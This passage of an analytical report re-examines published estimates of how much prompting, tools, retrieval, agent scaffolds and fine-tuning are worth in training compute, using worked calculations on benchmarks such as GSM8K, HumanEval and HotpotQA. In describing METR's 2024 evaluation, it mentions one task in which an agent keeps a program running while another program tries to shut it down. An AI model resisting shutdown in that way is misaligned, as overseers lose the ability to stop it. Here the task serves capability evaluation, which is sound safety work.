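The larger model has 3.4 times as many parameters, so a gain of 1.5x means reasoning added about a third as many points as scaling up to 175B did. The 2x estimate for HellaSwag is odd because reasoning lowered the 175B model's score on that benchmark from 71% to 66%. Either the effect reversed between the two sizes or the estimate is mostly noise.

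The AQuA gain of 0.05x is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Without the prompt, the 175B model did worse than the 52B model, so the line slopes downwards and the formula matches higher scores to smaller models. The figure would mean that a 2.6B model without reasoning could match the 52B model with it. On a downward line, a more helpful prompt would produce an even lower "gain".

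Reasoning helped the 175B model most on AQuA, raising its score from 28% to 43%. The claim that the gain is 2x or less excludes AQuA, which is also the only clearly mathematical benchmark of the eight.

### How an undertrained model inflates the gain

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for the lower figures. The tasks were less mathematical, and the models had probably had a better balance of size and training data than PaLM. The effect of the second can be worked out in four steps:

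1. With 780 billion tokens, the 62B PaLM model had about 13 tokens per parameter, which is fairly close to the recommended 20. The 540B model had only 1.4.
2. Training the 540B model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.
3. A well-balanced model could therefore probably have matched PaLM 540B with less compute. Suppose it needed only a third as much, or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
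4. The 62B model used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If it beats the 540B model thanks to a prompt, the lower bound on the gain should be 8.4/2.9, or about 2.9x, instead of 8.7x.

The "third" in step 3 is only an example. In general, if a well-balanced model could match the larger model with 1/w of the compute, the lower bound is too high by a factor of w.

The curve-fit method has the same problem, because an undertrained large model makes the baseline too flat. Suppose a well-balanced model with the compute of PaLM 540B had scored 25% on GSM8K instead of 17.9%. The estimated gain at 62B would fall from about 200x to about 17x, although the prompt and the model using it would not have changed.

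This correction could affect some of the original results more than others. On GSM8K, the 62B model with reasoning beat the 540B model by 12 points, so it might still have beaten a better-trained large model. On MAWPS, the margin was only 1.1 points, and a slightly better large model would have removed the lower bound.

The 8B model also biases the 67x estimate downward. It was trained on almost 100 tokens per parameter, far more than the recommended ratio, so a well-balanced model could have achieved the same score with less compute. Because the undertrained 540B model biases the estimate upward, the net effect isn't clear.

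### Why the two estimates differ

Most of the fall from 9x to below 2x probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. The 9x estimate used only the benchmarks with the highest gains. With the same baseline model, PaLM 540B, the median gain on the benchmarks of Wei and colleagues is about 3x. The second estimate covers all eight benchmarks, and the median of its seven usable figures is 1.4x. The undertraining of PaLM 540B may explain much of the remaining difference between 3x and 1.4x.

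The balance between parameters and training data in the later models is also uncertain. Lanham and colleagues do not describe the models' pre-training in detail, and Davidson and colleagues infer from the paper's date that the models were less undertrained than PaLM. They also assume that the 52B and 175B models were trained on the same number of tokens. If so, the larger model had less than a third as many tokens per parameter, and some of the same bias could remain.

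Wei and colleagues also included eight worked examples in their prompts for most of the mathematics benchmarks, while Lanham and colleagues included none. The wording of the examples can matter too. On a task that required tracking coin flips, the 137B model scored 99.6% when one author wrote the reasoning in the examples and 71.4% when another did. An estimate from one prompt may therefore not apply to chain-of-thought prompting in general.

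Lifland and colleagues settle on about 3x for an average task, as a compromise between the original 9x and the later figures of around 1.5x. The median across the benchmarks of Wei and colleagues is also about 3x. This figure is a reasonable summary for large models of that period, but the gain could be far higher on multi-step mathematics and below 1x on tasks where reasoning worsens performance.

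### Models that reason without being asked

Step-by-step prompts already had mixed effects on the chat models of 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested these prompts on abstract reasoning puzzles with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller open model, and found no overall improvement. GPT-3.5 did better on two datasets, but all three models did worse on a multiple-choice version of one of those datasets.

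*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions for GPT-4. In one experiment, the model sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it only after its answer. Reasoning after the answer is unlikely to help, because in the GSM8K experiments of Wei and colleagues it left the score about the same as with no reasoning. But when a stricter prompt made GPT-4 reason first, it still did worse than with no reasoning.

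These results concern models that could answer directly. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it, so their baseline scores already include the benefit of reasoning. Telling such a model to think step by step should give a gain close to 1x, unless the prompt makes it reason better than it would by default.

Reasoning models still benefit from reasoning, but they learn to do it in training instead of relying on the prompt. Multiplying a reasoning model's training compute by 9, or even by 3, to account for chain-of-thought prompting would therefore count the same improvement twice.

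## Tool use: gains from none to over 200x

A tool can supply something a model lacks, such as exact arithmetic, today's date or the text of a web page, whereas a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from about 1x to over 220x for three systems that use tools or look up text.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J produced most of the training data itself:

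1. A prompt with a few examples asks GPT-J to insert tool calls into ordinary web text.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
3. The program keeps a call only if the call and its result together make the next words easier for GPT-J to predict. The comparison is with no call at all, or with a call that returns nothing.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in place.

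For example, if a sentence says that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, a calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict. After fine-tuning, the model writes such calls in its own answers, and a program runs the tool and inserts the result.

Toolformer beat the 175B GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-J took 1.5 × 10^22, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20x. On question answering, Toolformer lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT-66B, a Meta model trained with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which gives a gain of over 7x. Davidson and colleagues found no significant improvement on translation, which corresponds to a gain of about 1x.

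GPT-J, OPT and GPT-3 belong to different families, with different training data. A smaller model can therefore beat a larger one without any enhancement, and in some of these tests it did:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | OPT-66B | GPT-3 175B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (facts) | 17.8% | 22.1% | 33.8% | 21.6% | 26.8% |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
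| Dateset (dates) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Web Questions | 18.5% | 18.9% | 26.3% | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| Natural Questions | 12.8% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 45.7% | 65.9% |

Unmodified GPT-J beat OPT-66B on Natural Questions and GPT-3 on Dateset. By the lower-bound method, GPT-J would have a gain of over 7x on the first and over 20x on the second without any change to the model. With its tools disabled, Toolformer also slightly outperformed GPT-3 on ASDiv. Schick and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on many worked calculations had improved the model's arithmetic.

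The choice of reference family matters for question answering too. A straight line from GPT-J to GPT-3 gives Toolformer a gain of about 9x on Web Questions, 4.5x on Natural Questions and 2x on TriviaQA. The last two are below 7x. This line also mixes families, so it is no more reliable than the comparison with OPT, but the disagreement shows that "over 7x" is not a true lower bound.

In the translation test, the model reads an English paragraph and answers, in English, a question about it written in one of six other languages. A gain of 1x is the more sensible figure here, because Toolformer beat plain GPT-J in only three of the six languages. The method used for the other tests would suggest a gain of over 20x, since Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five languages. But GPT-3 did badly mainly because it often failed to answer in English as instructed.

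Switching the tools on raised the same model's score on ASDiv from 14.8% to 40.4%, so differences between families cannot explain that improvement. But the comparison cannot establish how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement.

Toolformer sent 98% of the factual questions to the question-answering system, a separate language model that other researchers had trained for that purpose. The gain on these questions does not include the compute used to train that model.

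### WebGPT and the value of demonstrations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models to browse the web. The model receives a text version of the current page and replies with a command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After up to 100 commands, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted. It learned this from about 6,000 demonstrations by people, mostly answering questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

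The survey lists a gain of over 13x for teaching a model to use a browser, but the calculation compares browsing models only with each other. An eightfold increase in demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from a 13B model to a 175B one, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The 13x figure therefore measures the gain from more demonstrations, not from the browser.

The average trends that Nakano and colleagues report give a similar result. They scored answers with a model that predicts human preferences. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 points, and each doubling of the parameters added roughly 0.09. Eight times as many demonstrations means three doublings, or 0.39 points, which is worth

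2^(0.39/0.09) ≈ 20x

in parameters. The parameter trend was noisy, so 13x and 20x are compatible. Measuring the browser's own gain would require scores on the same questions for GPT-3 models without one.

### A benchmark on which larger models did worse

A comparison of that kind does exist for TruthfulQA, and the gain was the largest of the three systems. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One score is the percentage of true answers. "No comment" counts as true, so a second score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

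A 760M WebGPT model beat the plain 175B GPT-3 on both scores. It wrote four answers to each question and submitted the one that a model of human preferences rated highest, so the result reflects both browsing and best-of-n selection. GPT-3 had about 230 times as much training compute (Davidson and colleagues write 220), so the gain is over 220x.

Lin and colleagues also tested plain GPT-3 models of four sizes:

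| GPT-3 model | True | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 18.2% |

On the first score, the baseline falls as models grow. The plain 350M model beat the 175B one, so the lower-bound method would give it a gain of over 500x without any enhancement. On the second score, the baseline is nearly flat, and the same method would give the plain 1.3B model a gain of over 130x.

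The curve-fit method does no better. Between 350M and 175B parameters, the percentage of true and informative answers rose by about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The best WebGPT model reached 54%, and extending the line from 18.2% to that score gives a meaningless gain of about 10^24.

Larger models probably did worse because they were better at reproducing what people write, including misconceptions. The smallest model answered the mirror question by saying only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Question selection also lowered the 175B model's score, because Lin and colleagues had discarded draft questions that it consistently answered correctly. But it was also less truthful than the 350M model on the 380 questions they added without this filter.

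WebGPT improved on TruthfulQA by a large margin, scoring 54%, about three times as high as plain GPT-3. The 220x figure adds little information about this improvement, because it mostly reflects which sizes of GPT-3 were available. If OpenAI had trained a model ten times larger that scored the same as plain GPT-3, the gain would have been over 2,200x.

The baseline slowly began to rise again with later models. Lin and colleagues extrapolated that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, would need 10^20 parameters to score 48% on a multiple-choice version of the test. They had only three data points for this extrapolation, and they expected faster progress in practice.

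### Retrieval and overlapping text

RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), looks up text without the model having to generate a query. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database and passes them, along with the text that followed them, to extra layers in the model, which help predict the next chunk. Adding these layers to an existing model took less than 3.3% of its original training compute.

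The gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated depend heavily on the text that the model has to predict:

| Dataset | Gain from retrieval |
| --- | --- |
| C4 (web pages) | 8x and 17x, for two model sizes |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | over 43x |
| Curation Corpus (summaries of articles) | almost none |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | almost none |

These models come from one family and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison is cleaner than Toolformer's. The smallest had thousands of training tokens per parameter, far above the recommended 20, which biases the gains downward.

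Overlap between the test text and the database has the opposite effect. Borgeaud and colleagues removed the Wikitext103 test articles from their Wikipedia data, but copies of some passages remained elsewhere in the database. They measured the effect of database size with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Without retrieval, a model had a perplexity of 23.0 on Wikitext103. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered this to 19.0, and retrieval from the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens lowered it to 3.9. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this drop to overlap.

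Borgeaud and colleagues conclude that only a modest fraction of RETRO's overall improvement came from copying overlapping text. Retrieval also helped with passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest text in the database, and with Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited after the researchers collected their data. The fraction due to overlap is probably larger for the 43x figure, because Wikitext103 is where the model could benefit from overlap most directly. Recalculating the gain on low-overlap passages alone would show whether it is.

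Overlap is not always a flaw, since a search engine is meant to find text that already exists. A high gain on overlapping text is a fair measure for someone whose questions are answered in the database, but it is weak evidence of performance on new problems.

### One weakness or many skills

With a calculator, Toolformer was far better than GPT-3 at arithmetic, but GPT-3 scored higher on all three question-answering tests, by 17 points on TriviaQA. The "over 20x" figure therefore doesn't mean that Toolformer matches GPT-3 on every task.

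The geometric mean is a better way to average gains across tasks than the ordinary mean. Suppose a calculator gives a gain of 100x on one task in ten and 1x on the rest. The ordinary mean is about 11x, and the geometric mean is about 1.6x. If the score without the calculator rises at the same rate with the logarithm of compute on every task, about 1.6 times as much training compute would raise the average score as much as the calculator does.

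An average can also hide how much a tool matters for a particular task. A model that plans correctly 80% of the time and calculates correctly 30% of the time will solve about 24% of problems that require both. A perfect calculator raises this to 80%, although the model's planning has not improved. For the same reason, a narrow tool can matter a great deal for safety. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals.

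A model also needs some general ability before tools can help it. When Schick and colleagues applied their method to smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters did no better with most tools than without them. Training compute and tools are therefore partly complements, which a compute-equivalent gain does not show.

### Scores with and without tools today

Developers of current models often publish scores with and without tools on the same benchmark. The difference shows how many points the tools add. Converting it into a compute-equivalent gain also requires a baseline of tool-free scores from at least three models in the same family, with the same limit on reasoning length and known or estimated training compute.

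The tool-free score can be misleading if the developer trained the model to use tools. With its tools off, Toolformer solved about twice as many ASDiv problems as plain GPT-J. With its tools on, it scored 26 points higher than it did without them and 33 points higher than GPT-J. If a model has come to rely on its tools, its tool-free score could instead be too low, which would overstate the gain. If the tools include web search, the model may find the benchmark's answers online, so testers would have to block the pages that contain them.

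## Agent scaffolds: a tree-search agent and METR's experiment

A scaffold is a program that controls when to call a model, what text to show it and what to do with its output, whereas a tool gives the model something to consult. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold from 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, put them in order, save them to memory and carry them out. The usual term for a model inside a scaffold is "agent".

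Davidson and colleagues reviewed about ten scaffolds but calculated gains for only one, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). They estimated its gain at over 10x on programming problems and about 400x on a set of factual questions.

### How LATS works

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines two earlier methods, ReAct and Monte Carlo tree search, in an agent called LATS. ReAct is a way of prompting in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and continues. Monte Carlo tree search is used by Go programs to explore possible moves, with most of the search focused on promising ones. A ReAct agent follows a single path, so an early mistake can ruin the attempt. LATS can return to an earlier point and try something else, because this only requires giving the model the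 earlier text again.

Each node in the tree contains the question, the actions so far and their results. LATS repeats six operations until it succeeds or reaches a limit:

1. **Selection:** The program starts at the root and follows the most promising branch at each level until it reaches the end of the tree.
2. **Expansion:** The model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the program carries them out and records the results.
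3. **Evaluation:** The model scores each new node after seeing the result of its action. The program combines this score with one for self-consistency, which favours actions that the model proposes repeatedly.
4. **Simulation:** The program continues from the best new node until the attempt ends.
5. **Backpropagation:** The final result updates the average value of every node on the path.
6. **Reflection:** If the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program includes this in later prompts.

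In the first step, the program picks the node s with the highest value of

V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the average value of node s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w sets how much the program favours exploration. Suppose w is 1 and the program has visited the parent 10 times. A node with a value of 0.75 and 8 visits scores about 1.29, while one with a value of 0.5 and 2 visits scores about 1.57. The program therefore tries the second node, despite its lower value, because it has explored that node less.

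LATS works more simply on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. Each action is a complete program, and the model writes four tests for each problem. A program's value is the share of these tests it passes, so LATS doesn't need simulation. After eight rounds of five programs each, LATS submits the program with the highest value. The benchmark's own tests grade only this final program, so LATS can't use them to guide its search.

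### The HumanEval estimate

GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 86.9% of the HumanEval problems, and GPT-4 without a scaffold solved 80.1%. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Davidson and colleagues use outside estimates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The lower-bound method therefore gives a gain of over 10x.

The ratio of 10 could be too low. For another estimate in the survey, Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-3.5 used between 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure for GPT-3, and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. On that assumption, GPT-4 used between 10 and about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.5.

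GPT-4's score is uncertain too. Lifland and colleagues found four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scores higher than the first three and 0.1 points lower than the last. With a baseline of 87%, "over 10x" would become a rough point estimate of 10x under the survey's rules.

The 80.1% also appears to come from an earlier paper on Reflexion, an agent that retries a task after writing a reflection on its failure. If so, the comparison with LATS may mix two set-ups, and scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the set-up. In another result that Lifland and colleagues collected, GPT-4 solved 84.1% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts, which is lower than the 87% another paper reported for a single attempt.

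The table below shows how much the choice of baseline matters in the curve-fit method. The second column uses a straight line from GPT-3.5's score without a scaffold, 48.1%, to each of the four GPT-4 scores. The third column is for GPT-4 with LATS, which solved 94.4% of the problems, and uses an S-curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to the HumanEval scores of eleven models.

| GPT-4 without a scaffold | Gain for GPT-3.5 with LATS | Gain for GPT-4 with LATS |
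| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | about 110x | about 66x |
| 80% | about 16x | about 17x |
| 82% | about 14x | about 13x |
| 87% | about 10x | about 6x |

Lifland and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20x on HumanEval. Their curve gives this figure for GPT-4 if its baseline is 79%, the average of the four scores. The same curve gives about 49x for GPT-3.5.

A later version of the LATS paper reports 92.7% instead of 94.4% for GPT-4 with LATS. With the 79% baseline, this lowers the estimated gain from about 19x to 11x. Near the top of the scale, a change of less than two points can remove almost half of the estimate.

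LATS almost certainly helped on HumanEval, since GPT-3.5's score rose by nearly 40 points. But the published data are compatible with compute-equivalent gains from roughly 6x to over 100x, so the "over 10x" estimate is uncertain.

LATS also needs far more inference compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated an 80-fold increase, based on eight rounds of five programs with two model calls per program. Lifland and colleagues later estimated an increase of about 168-fold, based on eight rounds of 21 calls, and LATS's developers confirmed this figure. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both compute-optimal, GPT-4 would have about 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of 10), so GPT-3.5 with LATS would use about 50 times as much compute per problem as a single answer from GPT-4.

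### The HotpotQA estimate

HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Davidson and colleagues derived the 400x figure in three steps:

1. In a separate paper on fine-tuning agents, GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting. With ten times as much training compute for GPT-4, the baseline rises by 15 points per tenfold increase.
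2. In the LATS paper, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct and 71% with LATS, a difference of 39 points.
3. The gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400x.

Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because the line goes through only two data points. The gain would be about 1,800x if GPT-4's lead had been 12 points, and about 150x if it had been 18. The calculation also extends the line far beyond the data, to a model with 40 times GPT-4's training compute.

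The 71% is not the score of LATS alone. It belongs to a combined version that first searches through chains of thought without looking anything up, and switches to ReAct with Wikipedia access if that fails. LATS with ReAct alone scored 61%. The starting point could also be different, since Zhou and colleagues tested several simpler methods:

| Comparison on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 | Difference | Gain |
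| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct (32%) to combined LATS (71%) | 39 points | about 400x |
| ReAct (32%) to LATS (61%) | 29 points | about 86x |
| ReAct, best of 50 attempts (38%) to LATS (61%) | 23 points | about 34x |
| Reflexion (51%) to LATS (61%) | 10 points | about 5x |

Lifland and colleagues also estimate a gain of about 400x, but for LATS without the combination. They estimate about 1,800x for the combined version. They use score increases of 39 and 49 points, which imply a starting score of 22%, but GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ordinary prompting in the LATS paper. The two estimates of 400x therefore agree only by coincidence.

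The agents also received help that a plain model did not. Zhou and colleagues note that the HotpotQA environment had access to the correct answer. An agent could learn that its answer was wrong and try again, for up to 50 attempts. The score therefore partly measures how often the agent finds the right answer when the environment checks its attempts, which is easier than answering a question once.

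But retries alone don't explain the result, because 50 attempts with ReAct raised the score by only 6 points. The model's evaluations of its own progress seem to matter most. Without them, LATS's score fell from 61% to 37%, about the same as ReAct's score with 50 attempts. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with a simpler search lowered the score to 42%, and removing the written reflections lowered it to 56%.

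### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

HumanEval and HotpotQA allow a comparison with a bare model, which can write a function or answer a question from memory. But repairing a server or buying something from a website requires running commands or clicking links, which a bare model can't do, so it would score zero on these tasks however much compute was used to train it.

The gain is therefore undefined. Calling it infinite would not distinguish a scaffold that completed 1% of the tasks from one that completed 90%.

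Davidson and colleagues leave many scaffolds without an estimate for this reason. One such scaffold, Voyager, plays Minecraft by writing code for each new skill and saving it for reuse. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with it on tasks that require acting online.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing scaffolds with one another instead. A researcher would run a simple scaffold with several models of known training compute and fit a curve g that relates compute to score. If a better scaffold raises a model with training compute C to a score of P, the scaffold's gain is g⁻¹(P)/C. This is the curve-fit method, except that the simple scaffold lets the baseline models attempt the task.

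The result doesn't measure how much a scaffold helps compared with having none. It also depends on the quality of the simple scaffold used as the baseline, because a badly written one would make any alternative look good.

Studies often compare scaffolds without testing enough models to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, where an agent must buy an item that matches a description. With GPT-3.5, ReAct succeeded 28% of the time, Reflexion 35% and LATS 38%. LATS's lead over Reflexion amounts to one or two of the 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues report no scores for a larger model, so there is no way to convert the improvement into training compute.

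### METR's experiment

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more extensive comparison in March 2024. METR wanted to know how much more capable an agent could become with modest extra effort, partly to inform the safety margins developers use when testing models. It measured success rates and did not calculate compute-equivalent gains.

The experiment used 195 tasks in 12 groups. Some were practical, such as fixing a fault on a server, building a simple web service or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Others were difficult questions that the agent could research online, or estimates it had to make without internet access. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. It gave each agent up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance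 had levelled off.

METR built a series of increasingly sophisticated agents. The first three used the same basic scaffold, which could run Python and system commands, with three versions of GPT-4: the raw pre-trained model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. The later agents kept the June model and improved the scaffold:

- The first change was to use OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
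- METR then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning.
- Finally, a reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best of eight possible actions at every step.

| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-trained GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

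OpenAI's post-training therefore had a much larger effect than METR's own improvements, which were not statistically significant. Post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced agent.

That comparison allows a rough conversion to training compute. Suppose GPT-4 had ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that this added 26 points, METR's unrounded figure for the effect of post-training. METR's 8-point improvement would then be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. If the errors in the two success rates are independent, the improvement could be from about 0 to 16 points, which corresponds to 1x to about 4x.

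This is far below the LATS estimates, although the benchmarks and methods were very different. METR could not test LATS or Reflexion on its tasks because both methods rely on the agent being able to submit several answers and receive feedback on each. Many real tasks don't provide that feedback either.

METR tested two ready-made scaffolds with the same model: AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from LangChain, a software library for building agents. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, even though METR had adapted them to its system. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse. These differences can also distort comparisons, since METR's best agent would have shown a larger gain if the baseline had been AutoGPT.

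METR gave two main reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one task. This selection may have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained GPT-4, so a better prompt could have raised that model's 5% score and reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

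Other limitations could make the estimates too low:

- The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI's post-training may have left more room for easy improvements.
- METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and full access to the parameters might have allowed larger gains.
- It left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.
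- It developed its improvements mostly for GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, the older model might have done better, and each point of improvement would then be worth more in training compute.

METR considered the results inconclusive. They suggest that scaffolding added less once a model had competent post-training, but they concern models from 2023.

### Can a model absorb a scaffold's benefit?

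If developers can train a model to do internally what a scaffold makes it do, later models will gain less from the scaffold. This happened with step-by-step prompts, which add little to a model that reasons by default. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) examines when such training is possible for scaffolds.

They first ran a model inside a scaffold and recorded everything it did, then trained a second model, the student, to reproduce these records without the scaffold. The first experiments used tiny models with about 680,000 parameters on two tasks: writing correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

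Students of the same size as the original model did not match its performance with the scaffold. More records, longer training and different record formats made little difference. But the gap narrowed or disappeared in three cases:

- **Larger students:** With enough parameters, students matched the original model with its scaffold and eventually did better.
- **Simpler scaffolds:** A student of the same size could learn a scaffold that deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again. It matched the scaffold on familiar kinds of problem but not fully on unfamiliar ones.
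- **Longer reasoning:** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model trained to write out at least 19 of them did as well alone as with a scaffold.

Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a student can fail. Their example is a map of one-way roads between N towns, where the task is to determine whether any route leads from one given town to another. With a scaffold, the model only has to determine whether a road goes directly from one town to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns it has reached, uses the model to check which roads lead out of them, and adds any new towns to the list. This takes at most N² calls to the model.

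The student has to answer the whole question from the map. Gai and colleagues prove that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable (polynomial) size can do this for every map if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with the map's size. The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. This means that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that a step-by-step search can solve with very little memory.

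The theorem does not show that scaffolds will remain necessary for current models. It requires a correct answer for every possible map, while a useful model only has to handle the cases that arise in practice. Reasoning models can also write much longer chains of thought than the theorem allows.

Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. Their scaffold asked the model for several solutions, then had it combine groups of solutions into new ones until one remained. The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the scaffold, which used 85 calls. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters did better than Qwen3-1.7B with the scaffold.

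The larger student, with 4 billion parameters, had also learned from the scaffold's records, so we can't conclude from its score that the scaffold was worth 4/1.7, or about 2.4, times as much training compute. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain would require that model's score without this training.

Another test used QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. No scaffold with seven or fewer calls clearly improved its results. One with 40 calls did, but its full record was more than five times as long as the limit Gai and colleagues considered for training a student. The test problems came from QED-Nano's own training set, which may have left little room for improvement.

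The gain from a scaffold can therefore differ between models. A model trained to plan and correct itself may benefit little from a simple scaffold but still benefit from a long search.

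## Combining several enhancements

Most AI products combine several enhancements. A coding agent might use a fine-tuned model, a long prompt, a set of tools and a program that picks the best of several attempts. The combined gain is probably smaller than the product of the individual gains, because two enhancements can fix the same mistakes. Five enhancements with gains of 5x each would therefore probably have a combined gain of less than 3,125x, but the published results give little idea of how much less.

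### Minerva

Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific text. The usual methods of cleaning web text often remove mathematical symbols and formatting, so Minerva's developers changed the process to keep them. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as PaLM's original training, the largest share in the 2023 survey. Minerva also used majority voting, with more than 64 answers per question on the hardest benchmarks. Sixty-four answers from the 8B model take about as much inference compute as one answer from the 540B model.

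Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains with the curve-fit method:

| Enhancement | MATH | OCWCourses (university science) | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM (science exams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 1,700x | 67x | 5x | 5x |
| Fine-tuning and voting | 1,200,000x | 2,400x | 6x | 12x |

They consider some of these figures implausibly high. Their summary table lists only "> 2000" for the two harder benchmarks. In their discussion section, they give a combined gain of 30x for the two easier ones, which matches neither 6x nor 12x.

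The published scores of the 8B and 540B models show where the million comes from:

| | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 25.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined gain, straight line | about 1,000,000x | about 7x |
| Combined gain, S-curve | about 1,200x | about 16x |

Fine-tuning and voting together added about 24 points on both MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, PaLM's score rose by only 7.3 points over a 67-fold increase in size, or 4 points per tenfold increase. The 23.9-point improvement is therefore equivalent to increasing the model's size by a factor of 10^(23.9/4), or about a million. On GSM8K, PaLM's score rose by 28.6 points per tenfold increase in size, so the 24.3-point improvement is equivalent to a factor of 10^(24.3/28.6), or about 7.

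Taken literally, the first figure means that plain PaLM would need about 4 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute to solve a quarter of the MATH problems, roughly 2,000 times the outside estimate for GPT-4. The calculation extends the line to a model about 15,000 times larger than the largest PaLM, assuming that scores keep rising as slowly as they did between 1.5% and 8.8%. Scores usually rise slowly at first and then faster. An S-curve from 0 to 100% through the same two PaLM scores gives a gain of about 1,200x, so the choice of curve changes the result by a factor of around 800.

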